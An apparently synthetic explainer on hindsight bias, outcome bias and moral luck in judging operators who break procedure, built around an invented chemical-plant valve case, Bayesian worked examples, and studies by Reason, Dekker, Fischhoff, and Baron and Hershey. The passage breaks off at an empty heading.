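# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging operators who depart from procedure

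## Procedure deviations and the two biases in judging them

People who run hazardous systems work under written procedures, such as checklists, emergency instructions, medical protocols and rule books. Sometimes they depart from a procedure on purpose because it looks wrong for the situation, too slow or impossible to carry out. A supervisor, investigator or court then has to judge the departure, nearly always knowing how things turned out. Psychologists have found that this knowledge changes the judgement even when it has no bearing on the quality of the decision. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it should affect blame. The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own under instructions from developers and users.

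### The valve case

In an invented case, an operator in a chemical plant sees the pressure reading on a vessel climbing. Opening a relief valve would lower the pressure, but the written procedure requires the operator to wait a few minutes for a second gauge to respond, and to open the valve only if the two gauges agree. The rule exists because gauges can stick, and opening the valve at normal pressure sends hot liquid into a vent line that cannot handle it. But a vessel that really is over pressure may burst before the second reading arrives. The operator knows all this and opens the valve at once, relying on the first gauge alone.

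In one ending, the gauge is right. The pressure falls, the vessel holds, and the plant manager thanks the operator for quick thinking. In the other, the gauge is stuck high and the pressure is normal. The hot liquid wrecks the vent line, the plant stands idle for a week, and the same manager starts disciplinary proceedings.

In both cases, the operator saw the same reading, knew the same things about gauges and vessels, and broke the same rule at the same moment. The cases differed only in the state of an instrument, which nobody in the control room could see. If both of the manager's verdicts are right, something other than the operator's conduct must make them right.

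### How the outcome gets into the judgement

Opening the valve early is a deviation, or departure, meaning an action that differs from what the applicable procedure prescribes. The term does not imply blame. Safety researchers more often write "violation", though many of them use it in a milder sense than the word suggests. Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes violations as usually deliberate but without malice. The person means to depart from the procedure but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows, which is true of the operator in both endings.

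An ex ante judgement uses only what the operator knew or could have known at the time. If last week's shift log recorded a sticking gauge, and reading the log was part of the job, the operator could have known about the problem, so the entry counts against them whether the outcome was good or bad. Only an ex post judgement, made with knowledge of the outcome, can take into account that the gauge had stuck on this occasion. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, defend the ex ante standard on the ground that an outcome, by itself, could improve a decision only if the decision maker were clairvoyant.

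Two separate biases pull a judge away from that standard. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more likely beforehand, or that the decision maker should have thought it more likely, than they would without knowing the outcome. Suppose two investigators, one for each ending, estimate how likely a stuck gauge was, using only what the operator could see. The one who has just photographed the ruined vent line will tend to give the higher figure. The conclusion that the operator took a bad risk follows logically from that figure, so the mistake is in the estimate and may not show in the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

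Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Suppose both investigators use the maintenance records to agree on how often gauges of this type stick. If the investigator whose case ended with a ruined vent line still thinks the decision was worse, a disagreement about probability can't explain it.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Write the judge's rating as

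R = f(p, o)

where o is the outcome and p is the probability of damage that the judge thinks the operator faced. With hindsight bias, p itself shifts with o: the judge who has seen damage puts in a larger p. With outcome bias, f(p, damage) is lower than f(p, no damage) for the same p. Baron and Hershey draw the same two routes as a diagram, one running from the outcome through judged probability to the evaluation and the other running straight to the evaluation. Fischhoff had demonstrated the first effect in 1975; they fixed the probabilities in order to isolate the second, and found it.

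Telling a review board the true odds of a bad outcome prevents hindsight bias from inflating its estimate of those odds, but outcome bias can still directly affect how it judges the operator's decision. In an ordinary investigation, nobody gives the board the odds, so both biases can make its verdict harsher, and a harsh verdict alone does not show which of them contributed.

It is less clear why the direct effect exists. Baron and Hershey suggest that people rely on a rule of thumb, that bad results come from bad decisions, which usually works but which they also apply where it doesn't hold. They also suggest that the outcome makes some arguments stand out. The risk of a stuck gauge was always a reason to wait, but once the vent line has broken, it is the reason that comes to mind, even for a judge who tries in good faith to imagine not knowing the outcome. Their third suggestion, which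 they did not test directly, is that people treat luck as a personal trait, as if some operators had a feel for when to open a valve.

Outcome bias, by definition, requires that the judge already know everything the decision maker knew, which is a demanding condition. Baron and Hershey call anything the decision maker knew and the judge does not "actor information". When such information exists, the judge may have good reason to treat the outcome as a clue to it.

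### Whether blame may depend on luck

The case against considering outcomes is stronger for rating a decision than for blaming a person. Moral luck is the idea that a person's blame or credit can depend on factors outside their control. In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel (1979) gives the example of a driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. The driver will feel to blame for a death if a child runs into the road and is killed, but otherwise has only a little negligence to regret, although the negligence is the same in both cases.

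The idea conflicts with a principle that most people accept when they hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the Control Principle: we can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under our control. It follows that we should not morally assess two people differently if the only other differences between them are outside their control. The two versions of the valve operator are such a pair. They differ in "resultant" luck, which is luck in how things turn out. Both differ in circumstantial luck from a colleague on the next shift who would have done the same but never faced the alarm.

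Nagel does not think the principle settles the matter. He argues that a person deciding under uncertainty may have no option that would be beyond reproach however it turned out, even given what the person knew, because "how things turn out determines what he has done". On this view, one of the operators has relieved a dangerous vessel and the other has wrecked a vent line. Nagel adds that the differing verdicts are not mere changes of mood after the event, since a person can say in advance how the verdict will depend on the result. Yet he grants that this seems absurd if responsibility is tied to control, and he offers no solution.

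According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman and others take a middle position, that a person can be responsible for more things without being more blameworthy. On this view, the unlucky operator is responsible for a wrecked vent line and the lucky one is not, but the manager has no reason to think worse of the unlucky one.

None of this justifies outcome bias in the narrow sense. Nagel accepts that we can assess a decision by what the person could have known, and denies only that this is all there is to morality. Baron and Hershey asked people about the quality of the thinking and did not ask about punishment, where they allow that severity may properly count. A manager who says "you thought badly" because the vent line broke is making a mistake on either account, though "you have done something terrible" is harder to dismiss.

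Although philosophers still disagree, organisations need a policy, and many have adopted a just culture, which means not punishing honest error while still sanctioning conduct that the organisation judges unacceptable. Vietnam Airlines' *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour* sets out such a policy as a table. One entry covers the "situational violation", in which employees cannot do the job within the rules and do it anyway instead of stopping. The employee receives mild discipline and coaching on the need to report the conflict, and the managers receive coaching too. The entry defines the conduct without mentioning damage, so the valve operator would receive the same treatment in both endings. But it fits the case awkwardly, because it assumes that employees can stop the job, and the operator could not stop the pressure from rising. A manager who is grateful to the operator for a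 good outcome may also never look the entry up.

### A broken rule and an unsound action

A disciplinary table of this kind starts from the broken rule. Mascini, who studied rule violations by industrial workers, points out that people who accuse workers after an accident assume that the workers should have known an accident would happen sooner or later, that the rules were good, and that the workers could have followed them. Any of these assumptions may be false.

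Reason, a psychologist known for research on human error, explains in the 2008 chapter why rules often fit the work badly. After each accident, managers amend the procedures to forbid whatever action contributed to it. Each amendment reduces the range of permitted actions but may not reduce the range of actions the work requires. British Rail, for example, forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But some couplings were too short to connect except when the buffers compressed, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them as they met. Some shunters died doing this every year.

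Whether the operator broke a rule and whether the action was sound are therefore separate questions. Reason, Parker and Lawton published a classification based on this distinction in 1998, and Reason's chapter sets out twelve varieties. The scheme sorts actions by whether a rule covered the task and suited the circumstances, whether the person followed it, and whether the action satisfied the person's own goals (Reason calls such actions psychologically rewarding). Reason ties the correctness of an action to how accurately the person perceived the hazard. In the table below, the examples in the first row and the last two are invented; the others follow Reason.

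| Rule | Variety of behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct and rewarding compliance | An operator who has seen gauges stick waits for the second one and is glad to |
| Good | Correct but unrewarding compliance | A worker wears a hard hat on a hot day |
| Good | Incorrect but rewarding violation | A driver does 100 mph for the pleasure of it |
| Good | Mistaken circumvention ("misvention") | The Chernobyl operators shut off safety systems to finish a test |
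| Good | Malicious circumvention ("malvention") | A vandal damages a railway |
| Bad | Incorrect but rewarding compliance | A worker sees that a rule is unsuitable and obeys it for comfort's sake |
| Bad | Mistaken compliance ("mispliance") | Workers on the burning Piper Alpha oil platform gather where the emergency procedure sends them, and most die |
| Bad | Correct violation | Piper Alpha divers ignore that instruction, climb down towards the sea and survive |
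| Bad | Correct but unrewarding violation | A worker rightly drops an unsuitable procedure and feels uneasy about it |
| Bad | Malicious compliance ("malpliance") | Train crews in a labour dispute take every rest period due to them, and the timetable collapses |
| None | Correct improvisation | An operator facing an unfamiliar leak works out which line to close |
| None | Mistaken improvisation | An operator facing the same leak closes a line that feeds the cooling system |

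The scheme helps break the habit of equating compliance with safety, but it is much less useful for keeping luck out of the verdict, as the valve case shows. If the pressure really was climbing, the instruction to wait was wrong and the operator committed a correct violation, but if the gauge had stuck, the instruction was right and the same act becomes a misvention. Reason's decision table never classes a departure from a good rule as correct, so the operator's perception of the hazard, which was supposed to decide correctness, has no effect on it. A judge can repair this by asking whether the rule suited the situation as the operator could see it before the outcome was known. But a judge who knows the outcome has to answer with an estimate that hindsight bias may already have distorted.

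Reason openly uses the outcome to judge improvisation, calling it correct if the result was good or acceptable and mistaken if not, but concedes that a failure here can be unlucky as well as mistaken. The chapter also applies this reasoning to military commanders. Nelson disregarded an order to disengage at Copenhagen and won, and Reason remarks that usually only the outcome of the battle settles whether such a deviation was correct. Elsewhere Reason is stricter about separating performance from luck. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of a later book by Reason, quotes the example of a sliced golf shot that bounces off a tree and onto the green, which "could hardly be called correct performance". Reason also holds that a pedestrian who fails to cross the street because of being struck by falling space debris has not made an error. The twelve-part scheme makes no such allowance for chance.

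The valve case also has a third ending, in which the operator waits as instructed and the vessel bursts. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes the operator's position as a double bind, because people can blame the operator for inflexibility if rigid compliance ends badly and for non-adherence if an adaptation does. Dekker's example is a passenger aircraft that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after smoke entered the cockpit. The co-pilot favoured a rapid descent, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. All 229 people on board died. Dekker does not claim that the faster descent would have saved them, and stresses how uncertain the crew were about the state of the aircraft and the time they had left. Dekker argues that demanding stricter compliance does not free operators from the bind, because they will then want more evidence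 before adapting, and gathering it takes time.

Departures from procedure are also far too common for their presence before an accident to prove much. Reason cites a survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in which only 58 per cent had the procedures open in front of them while working. More than half of the operators and 51 per cent of the managers used informal accounts of how to do the job, known as "black books". Dekker points out that deviations may be proportionally as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so an investigator who looks only at accidents and finds broken rules has not shown that breaking them made the difference. To show that, the investigator would also need to know how often operators broke the same rules when nothing went wrong.

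## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

What one bad result shows about an operator depends on the same comparison that an investigator needs for a group of accidents. A wrecked vent line is evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions wreck vent lines more often than good ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the judge knows.

### What the operator knew and what the judge knows

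Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor information is known only to the person who made the decision, judge information only to the judge evaluating it, and joint information to both. In the valve case, the gauge reading is joint information if the control system recorded it, while the technicians' later discovery that the gauge had stuck is judge information. If the operator also remembers that this gauge malfunctioned last winter, and nobody wrote it down, that memory is actor information until the operator mentions it and the judge believes it.

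The result of opening the valve is judge information too, so it cannot have guided the operator. Baron and Hershey argue that the result may count only by changing what the judge believes about the actor information. A judge who does not know the odds the operator faced can reasonably suppose that the odds were worse if the vent line broke than if it held. Baron and Hershey accept, as a first hypothesis, that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision if the judge knows nothing except the result. Relying on the result also makes more sense when decision makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

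They add that an outcome is no evidence of how much the decision maker valued each possible result. That seems too strong. An operator who cares little about the vent line will open the valve on weaker evidence and so will break the line more often. A break is therefore some evidence that the operator cared little about the line.

An outcome can also inform later decisions. Baron and Hershey note that a player who draws a card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck, unlike a player who draws from an ordinary deck. The broken vent line may be evidence that gauges of this type stick more often than anyone thought. That is a reason to change the gauges or the procedure, but it may imply nothing about an operator who could not have known.

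Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that studies of judgement by outcomes had failed to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz's *Either a medal or a corporal* had reported that Israeli officers considered the same military decision more justified when it succeeded. But an officer who reads that a disobedient commander won might be inferring, perhaps soundly, something about what the commander could see. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias, and accused Hershey and Baron of a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". A probabilistic version would run: bad decisions usually end badly, this decision ended badly, so it was probably a bad decision, a conclusion that may or may not follow, depending on the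 probabilities involved.

### How far one failure should move the judge

Suppose that 20 per cent of the operators who depart from the valve procedure are reckless, and that the judge cannot tell which. Reckless operators act on weaker evidence, so 22 per cent of their departures fail, compared with 6 per cent of sound ones. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others. Out of 1,000 departures, 200 are reckless, of which 44 fail, and 800 are sound, of which 48 fail.

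| | Fails | Succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless departure | 44 | 156 | 200 |
| Sound departure | 48 | 752 | 800 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

A judge who learns only that a departure failed knows that it is one of the 92 in the first column, of which 44 were reckless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(reckless | failure) = (0.20 × 0.22) / (0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.06) = 0.044 / 0.092 ≈ 48%

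For a success, the judge uses the second column:

P(reckless | success) = (0.20 × 0.78) / (0.20 × 0.78 + 0.80 × 0.94) = 0.156 / 0.908 ≈ 17%

One failure therefore raises the probability of recklessness from 20 to 48 per cent, while one success lowers it only to 17 per cent. The effects differ because failure is nearly four times as common among reckless departures as among the others (22 against 6 per cent), whereas success is common in both groups (78 against 94 per cent). With these figures, it takes about seven successes to cancel one failure.

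Lipshitz's charge is half right when applied to this case. The failure makes it much more likely that the operator was reckless, but the probability is still slightly below half, so a judge who concludes that the operator was probably reckless has gone too far. The result also depends heavily on the share of departures that are reckless. If only 5 per cent were, a failure would raise the probability of recklessness to about 16 per cent, and if half were, to about 79 per cent.

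*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, uses the same reasoning to argue that courts too often refuse to consider outcomes. In its example, 100 of 200 decisions are bad. Three quarters of the bad decisions turn out badly and three quarters of the good ones turn out well, so a bad outcome raises the probability of a bad decision from 50 to 75 per cent and a good outcome lowers it to 25 per cent. The odds are seldom so symmetrical for departures from procedure, because most risky acts end well. The essay concedes that jurors will rarely have such figures and do not reason this precisely, but argues that they can still revise their view in the right direction.

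Judges can also give an outcome too little weight. Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, report both outcome bias and "reverse outcome bias" in judgements of auditors' work. To show that a harsher verdict after a failure is biased, one has to know how much harsher it should have been.

A disciplinary board that meets only after failures also risks counting the same failure twice. *Hindsight Evidence* points out that every negligence case includes an injury, so the injury cannot make one case stronger than another. Likewise, 48 per cent is the board's starting figure for every operator who comes before it. If the board starts by assuming that about half of these operators are usually reckless, and then counts the broken vent line against this one, it makes this mistake. Repeating the calculation from 48 per cent gives about 77 per cent, which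 would be right for an operator who had failed on two separate occasions.

### When the judge knows everything the operator knew

The calculation worked because the judge did not know which kind of departure this was. Suppose an inquiry now establishes what the operator saw, what the log contained and how often such gauges stick, and that these facts put the chance of failure at 6 per cent. The judge may still be unsure whether running a 6 per cent risk was reckless, and may put the probability that it was at 30 per cent. But the chance of failure was 6 per cent whichever answer is right, so the failure changes nothing:

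P(reckless | failure, all the facts) = (0.30 × 0.06) / (0.30 × 0.06 + 0.70 × 0.06) = 0.018 / 0.060 = 30%

Any remaining doubt is about the standard, and a broken pipe is not evidence of what the standard should be. *Hindsight Evidence* illustrates this with a father who holds money for his children and bets half of it on black at roulette. Anyone can calculate that the chance of losing was 52.6 per cent. Whether the bet was prudent is still a question, though an easy one, and the result of the spin does not help answer it. People nevertheless let outcomes affect their ratings in such cases. Baron and Hershey found this with 20 students, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) confirmed it with 692 participants.

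Full knowledge is rare outside experiments. In Sherrod v. Berry, decided by a US federal appeals court in 1988, a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. The majority ruled that the jury should not hear the result of the search, because jurors must not have more information than the officer had. The dissenting judges thought the result could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The reasoning in *Hindsight Evidence* favors the dissenters, because the movement was actor information and the only full account of it came from the defendant. The majority's rule would have been much easier to defend if both sides had agreed on exactly what the officer saw.

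An experienced operator may notice things in the sound of a pump or the movement of a needle that a judge could not pick out even from a recording. *Hindsight Evidence* allows that the outcome can then be evidence of whether the operator read the situation competently, even when the judge has a picture of the moment. A judge may also have good reason to doubt the operator's account. Without such a reason, Baron and Hershey consider it bias to let the outcome override what the evidence establishes about the operator's knowledge.

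A failure is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, since a rise from 20 to 48 per cent is large and investigators can often find the facts that would settle the question. As they establish those facts, the outcome becomes less useful as evidence of them. If they find that the operator did not read the log, that counts against the operator. They should not then add the broken vent line as a second finding, because the break was a reason to suspect that the log had not been read.

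Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. In the table, 156 of the 200 reckless departures succeed, so a plant that investigates only failures would miss more than three quarters of the conduct it most wants to stop.

### Whether harm adds to blame directly

Someone could accept all of this and still think the operator who wrecked the vent line deserves more blame, because the harm adds to blame without being evidence of anything. The modern debate on moral luck began with two papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel in 1976. Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passenger in the cab will not feel. Other people rightly try to console the driver, but they would have doubts about one who accepted the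 consolation too readily.

Williams's other example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in the South Seas. Only success as a painter could justify the choice, and he cannot know when he leaves whether he will succeed. Williams counts only some kinds of failure against the painter. If an injury on the journey ends the project, he never finds out whether he was right, but if he paints and the work is poor, he was wrong. By analogy, a stuck gauge would count against the valve operator, who was relying on the gauge, but a lightning strike on the vent line would not.

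The legal philosopher Michael Moore, among others, holds that results change what a wrongdoer deserves. He points to the greater guilt people feel when they have caused harm. He also argues that anyone who disregards results because they depend on luck should, to be consistent, disregard the person's situation and character, which also depend on luck, and then there may be nothing left to blame. Norvin Richards argues instead that luck affects only what others can know about what a person deserves, which is close to the Bayesian argument.

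Susan Wolf takes a position between them. Wolf thinks two equally careless drivers are equally blameworthy, but that the one who killed someone should take responsibility for the death in a way the other need not. An operator who dismissed the wrecked vent line because the odds had been good would be failing to take this kind of responsibility, even if the manager had no complaint about the decision.

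The choice between these views is of limited importance to a disciplinary board, because neither gives it a reason to blame an operator whose departure from procedure was sound. On Moore's view, harm increases the blame for conduct that was already wrong, so it could justify treating a reckless operator more harshly after a failure. Williams's lorry driver is not at fault, and agent-regret is something the driver feels, not a penalty that others impose.

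### Penalties that depend on the harm

Baron and Hershey give two practical reasons why an organisation might scale penalties to harm even if blame does not vary with it. First, it is usually hard to find out what a person knew, and severe consequences are a clue to how negligent they were. Second, even when the facts are clear, a simple rule of punishing by results may set a clearer precedent for others. They liken the second argument to the utilitarian rationale for punishing the innocent, which suggests that it is an uncomfortable one.

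Another argument concerns fairness. The philosopher David Lewis compared punishing successful crimes more harshly than failed attempts to a lottery in which everyone who makes an attempt runs the same risk of the harsher sentence. On that view, two operators who open the valve on the same evidence take the same gamble, though only one loses. Lewis did not claim to have shown that such a lottery is just.

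In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) report an experiment in which one participant, the agent, chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of another, the principal. The principal then divided a sum between the agent and a third person. Principals punished agents for how the lottery came out even when the agents had not chosen it. The University of Melbourne's summary of the paper explains that, outside the laboratory, a risky venture that pays off was probably more promising than it looked, so an agent who passed it up may not have looked hard enough. The summary draws the "dismal lesson" that securing good behaviour may sometimes require holding people responsible for events they could not control.

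In the valve case, a penalty for every failed departure falls more heavily on the reckless. If the penalty is 100 units, the expected penalty is 22 for a reckless departure and 6 for a sound one. But there are so many more sound operators that they receive 48 of the 92 penalties. The penalty also discourages sound departures. If following the procedure protects operators from punishment even when the vessel bursts, a self-interested operator compares an expected penalty of 6 for departing with none for waiting, and waits, even when the operator can see that waiting is more dangerous for everyone in the plant.

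The plant could remove that distortion by penalising harm whichever course the operator took. Operators would then weigh the two risks much as the plant does, but the plant would be punishing people who had followed procedure. The penalty was useful because operators knew things the plant did not, so a better remedy is to reduce that gap. Where a recording shows what the operator saw, the plant can penalise reckless choices directly, including the 78 per cent that end well.

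Punishment can lead people to withhold the information needed for this. After the ValuJet crash of 1996, the editor of an aviation magazine argued that workers need some fear of prosecution. Dekker (2008) replies in *Just culture* that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors but not from making them. This reply is more convincing for slips than for deliberate departures. A nurse does not choose to pick up the wrong bag, but the valve operator chooses to open the valve, and fear could affect that choice for better or worse.

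The evidence on reporting applies to both kinds of act. Dekker cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports after the prosecution of air traffic controllers involved in a near-miss. This is a before-and-after figure from one case, so other causes may have contributed. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a fatal 1995 crash to bring manslaughter charges against the pilots. Other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. If one of those flights crashed, an investigator would know less about what the crew knew and would have to infer more from the outcome.

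### Blame for following and blame for departing

An operator who fears punishment cannot always find safety in the procedure. Dekker takes the idea of the double bind from Woods and Shattuck (2000), in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*. The operator's choice and the result give four combinations:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows the procedure | Supervisors see normal work and trust the procedure | Critics blame inflexibility: the operator ignored the situation |
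| Operator departs from it | Supervisors assume compliance, or value the operator's skill | Critics blame non-adherence: the operator broke the rule |

An operator can fairly be criticised for opening the valve or for waiting, but not for both in the same situation with the same information. An operator who opened the valve when the evidence in the control room favoured opening it made the better choice, even if a gauge turned out to be stuck. The same is true of an operator who waited when the evidence favoured waiting, even if the vessel burst. When the evidence was evenly balanced, neither choice deserves criticism. A supervisor who would have blamed the operator whichever choice failed is judging the result.

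Even with a perfectly fair judge, part of the bind would remain, because operators can still depart from procedure when they should comply, or comply when they should depart. Operators under pressure to comply want more evidence before departing, which prevents some harmful departures but leads to more harmful compliance. Relaxing the pressure does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of mistake, operators have to get better at recognizing which situations call for a departure. Dekker therefore recommends training in when and how to adapt, and mentions an airline concept called "controlled shedding", in which pilots practise which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded. Dekker admits that a way to train people for surprise in general remains elusive.

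Safe outcomes can also mislead. Dekker reports that in aircraft maintenance, supervisors take safe results as proof that mechanics follow the procedures, while the mechanics believe they succeed by improvising around missing tools and short turnaround times. Safe results then make each departure look like a sound basis for the next. How much a run of successes shows depends on how often the dangerous practice fails. If reckless departures fail once in 1,000 times and sound ones once in 10,000, a hundred successes in a row lower the probability that the practice is reckless only from 20 to about 19 per cent.

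Accident studies cover only the right-hand column, because they select their cases by outcome. Dekker's example is a study, done for an aircraft manufacturer, that named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Suppose investigators found deviations in 60 per cent of accident flights. If 60 per cent of safe flights also contained them, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and knowing that a crew deviated would not change the estimated chance of an accident. If only 10 per cent of safe flights contained them, deviation would be a serious warning sign. Dekker's objection therefore does not establish whether the deviations were harmless.

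### Who draws the line

In the 2008 paper, Dekker goes further and questions whether culpability is a fact that a judge can find. Reason and other advocates of a just culture want organisations to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, for example, would protect operators for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. Dekker objects that people construct culpability after the act, by choosing one way of describing what happened, and do not find it in the act itself. He therefore thinks the important question is who has the power to choose the description.

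Dekker's main example is a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations. Prosecutors charged the surgeon with manslaughter. The deaths could also be described as a problem with how hospitals integrate foreign doctors or check their skills, or with staffing, since the surgeon testified to having medical students as assistants instead of regular junior doctors. Each description suggests a different remedy.

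However, poor staffing may help to explain why the patients died, and the surgeon may still have worked below an acceptable standard, as a professional college had concluded about seven earlier cases. Reason can assert the second without denying the first. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which depicts accidents as the failure of several barriers at once, and stresses that it traces front-line workers' errors back to organisational failures. Someone who explains accidents this way can consistently hold that some individual conduct is unacceptable.

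Dekker is more persuasive about how much judgement it takes to draw the line. Reason's decision tree for culpability asks whether the person knowingly violated safe operating procedures. Dekker replies that people have to adapt written guidance to get the work done, and that the word "violation" implies that the worker was wrong and the rule right. This is not quite fair to Reason, whose later classification includes correct violations, but a manager using the decision tree may not have read the classification. Definitions of negligence require as much judgement, since somebody has to decide what is "reasonable" or "prudent".

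Dekker quotes one definition of negligence, from an aviation safety group called the Global Aviation Information Network, that also requires the action to have caused harm. Under this definition, an operator who recklessly opens the valve but causes no harm has not been negligent. That may suit a court deciding on compensation, but in a plant's disciplinary policy it would make the verdict depend on the outcome.

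The stronger claim, that culpability is only a label people apply, undermines Dekker's complaint about hindsight. Dekker writes that hindsight makes people overestimate the role of broken procedures and hides the dilemmas operators faced. That is a mistake only if there is a fact to get wrong. If the manager who thanks one valve operator and disciplines the other is just constructing culpability twice, neither verdict is wrong. A defender of the line can explain the error, because both operators had the same evidence and acted the same way, so a standard based on evidence and conduct must give the same verdict for both.

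For that purpose, the line has to stay in the same place when the outcome changes, and preferably when the judge changes too, but it does not have to be sharp. Dekker grants that judging culpability is possible, and objects mainly to guidance which implies that a just culture needs only a clear line. Who judges then matters in practice, even to someone who rejects the theory behind the question, because judges differ in how much of the operator's information they can recover. Fellow professionals can often see what the operator saw, but Dekker warns that they may sacrifice a colleague to keep outsiders away from the profession. Some countries place an aviation prosecutor inside the regulator, so that the prosecutor understands the work. But if lax oversight helped to cause the incident, the regulator has an interest in blaming the operator.

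## Experiments on judging decisions with known risks

Experimenters can test whether an outcome changes how people judge an operator's conduct by giving them the same story with different endings. An ordinary inquiry cannot test this, because the events it examines ended only one way.

### Estimating the odds after the event

The best-known experiments on hindsight date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage described the Gurkhas as few but brave and familiar with the mountains, and the older British commanders as used to fighting on plains. The students assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.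 One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

In one of Fischhoff's experiments, students read a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who were also told that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using two historical events and two therapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The proportional increase was largest for outcomes that students thought least likely when no outcome was reported,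 which is worrying for accident inquiries. But the lowest of those starting estimates was 6.3 per cent, so the pattern may not extend to accidents with odds of one in many thousands.

Such a rise is not necessarily a mistake, since learning that the Gurkhas won teaches a reader something about mountain warfare, and nobody knows what the true odds were in 1814. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to read the passages with an outcome attached and answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers could be checked, at least as a group, against those of students who had not been told the outcome. They still rated the probability of the reported outcome 9.2 points too high on average, so the instruction removed very little of the effect.

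In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who had read an outcome gave it 8.7 points more than students who had not. An investigator who asks what a reasonable operator would have expected has much the same task.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students rated this sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read of a British victory, 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 if they had read no outcome. A shift-log entry about a sticking gauge could similarly seem more important after the vent line has broken.

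Hindsight may also distort operators' own testimony. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication atlas kept by the open-science organisation FORRT, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the effect, with an average Cohen's d of 0.60 (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary). Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find it. Both also examined depressive symptoms, and they may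 report the same data. Since other studies have found hindsight bias in many tasks, the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in a given setting than on its existence.

### The heart operation

Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, which Fischhoff's students had to estimate. In their Experiment 1, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In the case that later researchers took up, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

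The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would be reasonable too, and 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

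The average gap between ratings was 0.70 across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending. Students rated the success higher in 44.3 per cent of the 140 comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the gap.

The gap varied widely between cases. There was practically none when a physician ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection, and it was only 0.25 when the heart patient made the decision himself. The largest gap, 1.23, came in a case that resembles the stuck gauge. A physician had to choose between two tests, equally good overall, to find out which of two diseases a patient had. The chosen test pointed to a disease that surgery always cures, so if the surgery failed, the test must have been wrong. The students knew how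 often the test gave wrong answers, yet their average rating for choosing it fell from −0.07 to −1.30 when the surgery failed.

Asked whether they should have taken outcomes into account, seven of the last eight students said no and one was unsure. Those seven had still rated successes higher than failures. Four students said they had not taken outcomes into account, and their gaps were 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71. The average of these, about 0.72, is no smaller than the gap for the whole group.

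### Ruling out other explanations

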